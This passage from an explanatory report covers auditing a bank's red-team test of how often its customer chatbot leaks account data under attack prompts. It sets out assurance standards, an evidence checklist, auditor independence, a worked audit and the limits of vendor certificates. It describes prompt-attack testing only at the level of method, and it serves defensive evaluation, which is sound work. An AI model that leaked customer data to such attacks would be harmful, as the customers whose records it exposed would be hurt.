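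| Attestation | An independent practitioner, usually an accounting firm | A stated claim, measured against stated criteria | Whether the reported leak rate is fairly stated |
| Certification | A certification body | A management system, product or person, measured against a standard | Whether the bank has an orderly process for managing AI |
| Laboratory accreditation | An accreditation body, usually national | A laboratory's competence in a listed set of methods | Whether the laboratory that ran the test can perform that method properly |

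Internal audit usually has the best access, because it can read every log and interview everybody. Outsiders have less reason to trust it, because the bank pays the auditors. Accreditation is the closest to what the bank's test needs, but it covers only the methods listed in the laboratory's scope. A laboratory accredited to test payment card security has no accredited method for chatbots unless its scope lists one.

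### What the standards demand and leave open

Attestation has the most developed rules about evidence. The international standard is ISAE 3000, and in the United States the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes its own standards. Under both, practitioners can accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable under ISAE 3000, and relevant, objective, measurable and complete under the AICPA's standards.

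Reliability is the difficult requirement for the bank. Under ISAE 3000, reliable criteria let different practitioners evaluate the same thing with reasonably consistent results. In the trial, three teams measured leak rates of 6.0%, 9.1% and 4.3% for the same assistant. If the criterion is only "leaks in no more than 5% of attacks", two practitioners could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The bank can make the criterion more reliable by specifying the attack families and their weights, the definition of a leak, and the accuracy required of the grader. That would narrow the bank's claim and let others check it.

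Practitioners also need enough evidence of good enough quality. ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to state a positive opinion, such as that the reported rate is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest otherwise. The standard doesn't set a required number of prompts or a maximum grader error rate for either level, so practitioners have to use their judgement or bring in an expert.

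The AICPA also has standards for agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant carries out a list of checks chosen in advance and reports the findings without an opinion. This may be the most honest option for a test as new as the bank's. A finding such as "We recalculated the score from the logs and got the same figure" is useful to a reader and hard to misunderstand.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published an accountability framework for AI in 2021, and NIST lists it as a resource under all three subcategories of MEASURE 1. It provides questions and audit procedures on governance, data, performance and monitoring, and it calls for performance metrics that are precise, consistent and reproducible. An auditor could take a work plan directly from it but would have to add a check that the metric is correct, because a grader that wrongly flags every masked card number can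 still be precise, consistent and reproducible.

An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, must choose methods of measurement that give valid results, and must define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. The standard does not prescribe the methods. The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals with testing more directly, and its second part applies established software testing practice to AI. An auditor can use it to judge whether the bank planned, ran and recorded its tests in an orderly way, but must still decide whether a grader that misses a fifth of leaks is acceptable.

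NIST hopes to contribute to these international standards through its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), a detailed outline on which it took comments until 12 September 2025. NIST planned to turn the outline into a full draft and give that to the US committee that works with ISO, after which NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor. The outline treats testing as one method of evaluation among many, and it would define validity, reliability and possibly measurement error. It also warns, as any audit report on a language model should, that evaluation results apply for a limited time and that many of them are only probabilistic.

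The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing validation. Under Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter, signatories whose models pose systemic risks should ensure that evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result should be correct in the test setting, indicate how the model behaves elsewhere, and be consistent when other people use the same data, code and conditions. That last requirement is narrower than what metrologists mean by reproducibility. The bank could meet it if Firm A reran the bank's files and also got 6%, even though Firm A's own test gave 9.1%. The code doesn't apply to the bank's assistant, but an auditor could use the three headings to organise a report.

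### The evidence file

Together, these texts and the earlier checks imply a list of evidence that an auditor could hand to the bank, though none of the texts contains one. Each row below starts with a claim the bank makes, often without noticing, when it reports a leak rate.

| Claim | Document | Auditor's test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test answers a stated question | The claim, limit and decision rule, with dates | Compare the dates with the first run | Somebody changed the limit after seeing a score |
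| The prompts represent the attacks in the claim | Each prompt's author, source, family and edits | Trace a sample of prompts to their source and read the deleted ones | Nobody can explain the weights or the deletions |
| The tested system is the one customers will use | Versions, settings, instructions and filters | Compare the record with the live system | A filter was on in only one of them |
| The score includes every attempt | Complete logs, with times and errors | Recalculate the score from the logs | Timeouts count as safe responses |
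| The tool detects leaks | Results for stubs, blank runs and planted leaks | Plant new leaks without telling the testers | The tool catches only the kinds used for tuning |
| The grader's error rates are known | The rubric, the separate human labels and the four counts behind the error rates | Have new people grade a sample blind | The file has one agreement percentage and no counts |
| The interval matches the claim | The code for the calculation and its assumptions | Recalculate with prompts as the unit | The code treats 2,000 responses as independent |
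| The result is stable | A register of all runs, including failed ones | Compare the register with records kept by others | Only the best run survives |
| The score is relevant to real use | Results from hired testers, fraud records and the plan for checking after launch | Compare the test's weak points with theirs | Nobody has compared the score with anything |
| The bank knows what it didn't test | Unmeasured risks, with reasons, owners and expiry dates | Compare the entries with what the assistant can do | Uploads are on, but the entry says they are off |
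| The evidence is still current | A log of changes and the checks repeated after each | Pick recent changes and look for the checks | The model is new and the score is old |
| The assessors were free to report a failure | Reporting lines, pay, and drafts with comments | Interview the assessors and compare drafts | The launch manager rewrote the conclusion |

The auditor should give more weight to records that the testing team could not have edited. For example, a claim statement saved in the team's folder is weaker evidence than the same statement in the minutes of a risk committee, because the minutes establish its date. The cryptographic fingerprint that the bank used for escrow likewise establishes the date of the prompts.

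A file like this takes work to assemble, and under the OCC's principle of proportion, the effort should match the risk. For a tool that helps staff find the holiday policy, the claim, the logs and a few planted cases would probably be enough. An assistant that any member of the public can ask about account records justifies all twelve rows.

NIST suggests that organisations document to what extent their metrics "provide accurate and useful measure of performance". The bank can best do this with the table showing that reviewers confirmed only 62 of the 120 flags. That table is more useful to an auditor than any page of a long methodology, and the file doesn't need polished prose.

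### Independence in practice

MEASURE 1.3 allows assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers, which gives the bank wide discretion in choosing assessors. The Playbook also refers to IEEE 1012, an engineering standard on verification and validation, which divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means that the assessors form their own view of the problem and don't rely on the developers' tools and assumptions. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and report to someone outside the project. Financial independence means that the project can't cut their budget.

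A colleague from the mortgage department who only runs the developers' tool relies on their test methods, though she may be independent of them in other ways. An outside firm may have its own prompts and grader but depend on the product team for its next contract. The auditor should therefore assess each kind of independence separately and ask who could have stopped a bad result from reaching the board.

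The Illinois act has rules on auditors' financial independence that other organisations could copy. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results. The audit report has to name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient. The bank could reduce that incentive by having the board's audit committee appoint the assessor for a fixed term of several years.

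An independent assessor who sees just the final report can check only its arithmetic. The Illinois act gives auditors access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but developers may ban copying or require auditors to read the materials on the developer's premises. The bank could reasonably set the same conditions for access to its 400 prompts.

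Assessors must also be competent, which can conflict with independence because the people who best understand a new tool are often those who built it. Under the Illinois act, auditors must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. The simplest arrangement for the bank may be a team in which an internal auditor controls the work and an outside specialist regrades responses and checks the statistics. The developers can answer questions, as long as they don't choose which responses the team reads.

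### An audit of the bank's test

Suppose the bank tells its board that version 2.3 leaks in 3.9% of attempts, which is within the 5% limit. The board asks an auditor to check this claim before the launch.

The auditor first recounts the results from the raw logs: 400 prompts with five responses each, 120 flags, 62 confirmed leaks, and 4 more leaks among the 470 unflagged responses that people read. Scaling those 4 up to all 1,880 unflagged responses gives 16, so the total is 78 leaks in 2,000 responses, or the reported 3.9%. She uses a script to check every response because checking a sample by hand would prove much less. If she checked 60 of the 2,000 labels and found no mistakes, up to about 5% of the labels, or 100 responses, could still be wrong, which is as many as the bank's entire limit.

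Next, she looks for runs missing from the report. The testing team's register lists 25 conversations from the first small run, 500 from tuning and 2,000 from the formal run, a total of 2,525. The bank's network gateway, which another department operates, recorded 4,525 conversations with the test copy, and the difference of 2,000 is exactly the number in a full run.

The team says it abandoned an earlier run because the account connection had dropped, and the logs show that 40 lookups failed. The grader flagged 131 responses in that run, or 6.6%, compared with 6% in the run the team kept. A dropped connection should reduce leaks, so it doesn't explain the higher rate, but two runs can differ by up to 1.1 points by chance. If the team had kept the lower of two equally good runs, the flagged rate would be about 0.2 points too low on average, or about 0.6 points if it had kept the lowest of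 ten. Leaving the abandoned run out of the register probably did little harm this time, but the team should have included it.

To check that the recorded configuration produces the reported behaviour, she draws 40 prompts at random, keeping the three attack families in their original proportions, and sends each five times. In the original run, 12 of the 200 responses to these prompts were flagged (6%), compared with 15 in hers (7.5%). With so few prompts, the two rates could differ by 3.3 points by chance, so the sample would reveal a missing filter but not a modest change. Because computer time is cheap and nobody has to read the responses, she also reruns all 400 prompts, and the flagged rate is 5.7%.

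Two people who have not worked on the assistant read 790 saved responses in random order, without labels: the 120 that were flagged, the 470 that the bank's reviewers had read, and 200 that nobody had read. This step takes the most time, about two days per reader at a minute per response. The readers uphold 60 of the 62 confirmed leaks and find 3 more among the 58 flags that the bank's reviewers had rejected. In all three, the assistant had described a customer in words. The readers agree with the bank about the 470 and find 3 leaks among the 200 that nobody had read.

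That makes 63 leaks among the flagged responses. The readers have now found 7 leaks in 670 unflagged responses, which suggests about 20 among all 1,880. The new estimate is 83 leaks in 2,000 responses, or 4.1%, with an interval of roughly 2.5% to 5.8% for prompts of the same kind.

Finally, she opens the plan that the bank approved before the test. It contains the 5% limit but doesn't state whether the best estimate or the whole interval has to be below it. US government auditing standards build a finding from the criteria, the condition, its cause and its effect, and hers follows them:

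> The bank reported a leak rate of 3.9% and concluded that version 2.3 meets its 5% limit. The logs and a blind regrade support an estimate of 4.1%, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 5.8% for similar prompts. The approved plan does not state whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the interval, so we cannot conclude that the assistant passed. The testing team left one complete run out of its register, and nobody outside the team had checked the register. We found no sign that this changed the result. The test covers single messages in English and does not support claims about longer conversations or other languages. Before launch, the bank should adopt a decision rule and apply it to a new run with new prompts. Someone outside the testing team should keep the register.

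The auditor finds little wrong with the score itself, but the plan doesn't say which of two pass/fail rules applies. The auditor asks for new prompts because the managers now know which rule would pass the old results and which would fail them, so they can no longer choose between the rules impartially.

### Certificates and mappings from vendors

Buying a tool that already comes with documentation may save the bank less of this work than it hopes. Each kind of document supports some claims about the tool, but usually fewer than the vendor advertises.

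| Vendor's document | What it supports | What the bank still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has a management system for AI that met the standard | Whether this tool's scores are accurate |
| SOC 2 report, an attestation about a service provider's controls | The vendor protects the data that the bank sends it | Whether the grader recognises a leak |
| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | The laboratory is competent in the methods in its scope | Whether that scope includes this test |
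| Mapping to MS-1 | The vendor has matched its features to NIST's actions | Whether any of those features works |
| Validation study | The tool performed as reported on the systems in the study | Whether the error rates apply to the bank's assistant |

A vendor's mapping of its tests to MS-1 deserves particular suspicion, because the vendor can complete it without any evidence that the tests are valid. None of the MS-1 actions in NIST's generative AI profile falls under MEASURE 1.2, the subcategory on whether metrics are appropriate. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim to cover every MS-1 action in the profile even if nobody has compared its grader's scores with human judgments.

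Mappings are modestly useful. They help a compliance officer find the relevant feature, and a blank row marks something the bank will have to do itself. The bank should ask which version of the profile the vendor used, especially if the bank hopes to rely on the Texas defence, which refers to the most recent version.

A validation study is much stronger evidence, but the bank should ask which systems the vendor tested, how common failures were (because precision depends on this), who labelled the responses, how many true and false positives and negatives there were, and whether the grader has changed since. If the vendor won't share the counts, the bank can plant its own leaks and label its own sample, which it would have to do anyway before relying on the score.

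The brochure's "NIST certified" claim is the easiest to assess because NIST doesn't certify testing tools. Since that claim is false, the bank should check the brochure's other claims too.

### Whether the science is ready for audit opinions

One objection to audit opinions on AI tests is that auditors have no agreed methods to apply. The Illinois act does little to resolve this, since it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. Those standards mostly cover how to conduct an audit and don't include a method for deciding whether a safety test measures safety.

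NIST's outline also supports the objection. In it, NIST warns that some characteristics can't be evaluated rigorously enough for high-assurance work because nobody can turn them into testable criteria, and that some properties of systems based on language models probably can't be established with complete certainty. The US banking agencies drew a similar conclusion about their own guidance when they left generative AI out of it.

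The Illinois House passed a bill requiring audits by 110 votes to 0, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These votes aren't evidence about the science, but there are also decent arguments for requiring audits. The audits begin in 2028, and demand for them gives people a reason to write standards and train auditors. Much of what the auditor has to check, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and published the results, requires no new science.

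Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out an opinion either. Financial auditors routinely give opinions on accounts with uncertain estimates, such as a bank's future losses on loans. They examine the method, data and assumptions, and judge whether the estimate is reasonable under the accounting rules, without promising that it will prove right. An auditor could assess the leak test's 4.1% figure and its interval in much the same way.

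The comparison is imperfect because accounting rules exist for loan losses, but there are no agreed rules for leak rates. Loan losses also show up in later accounts, which eventually expose a bad method and embarrass whoever approved it, while a leaked address may never be traced to the assistant. Auditors of AI systems would therefore get far less feedback on the methods they approved unless companies also looked for incidents after launch, for instance by planting fictitious customers in the live database.

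One response is to state how much confidence an audit can support. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier AI companies. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would let a reader distinguish a week of testing through a public interface from a year with access to logs and staff, when both would otherwise be described as "independently audited".

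Buyers may mistake an audit's level for a grade of the product, even though a thorough audit can find that the product is terrible. Companies may also choose the lowest level that still sounds respectable. Both problems are manageable if the auditor publishes the level with the findings and procedures. Vague constructs are a harder problem because more access doesn't fix them. An auditor who spent a year inside the bank still couldn't give an opinion on whether the assistant "respects privacy" until the bank defined the phrase.

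For now, whether an auditor can give assurance depends on the statement the bank wants signed. An auditor could already give reasonable assurance that the bank ran the test as described, included every run and calculated the score correctly, because all of that is in the records. With a statistician and people to read responses, the auditor could also support a statement that the leak rate for prompts of the stated kind is between 2.5% and 5.8%. No auditor should sign a statement that customers' data is safe from attackers. As long as three competent teams can test the same assistant and get results anywhere from 4.3% to 9.1%, an opinion that it meets a 5% limit needs to specify which team's test it relies on.
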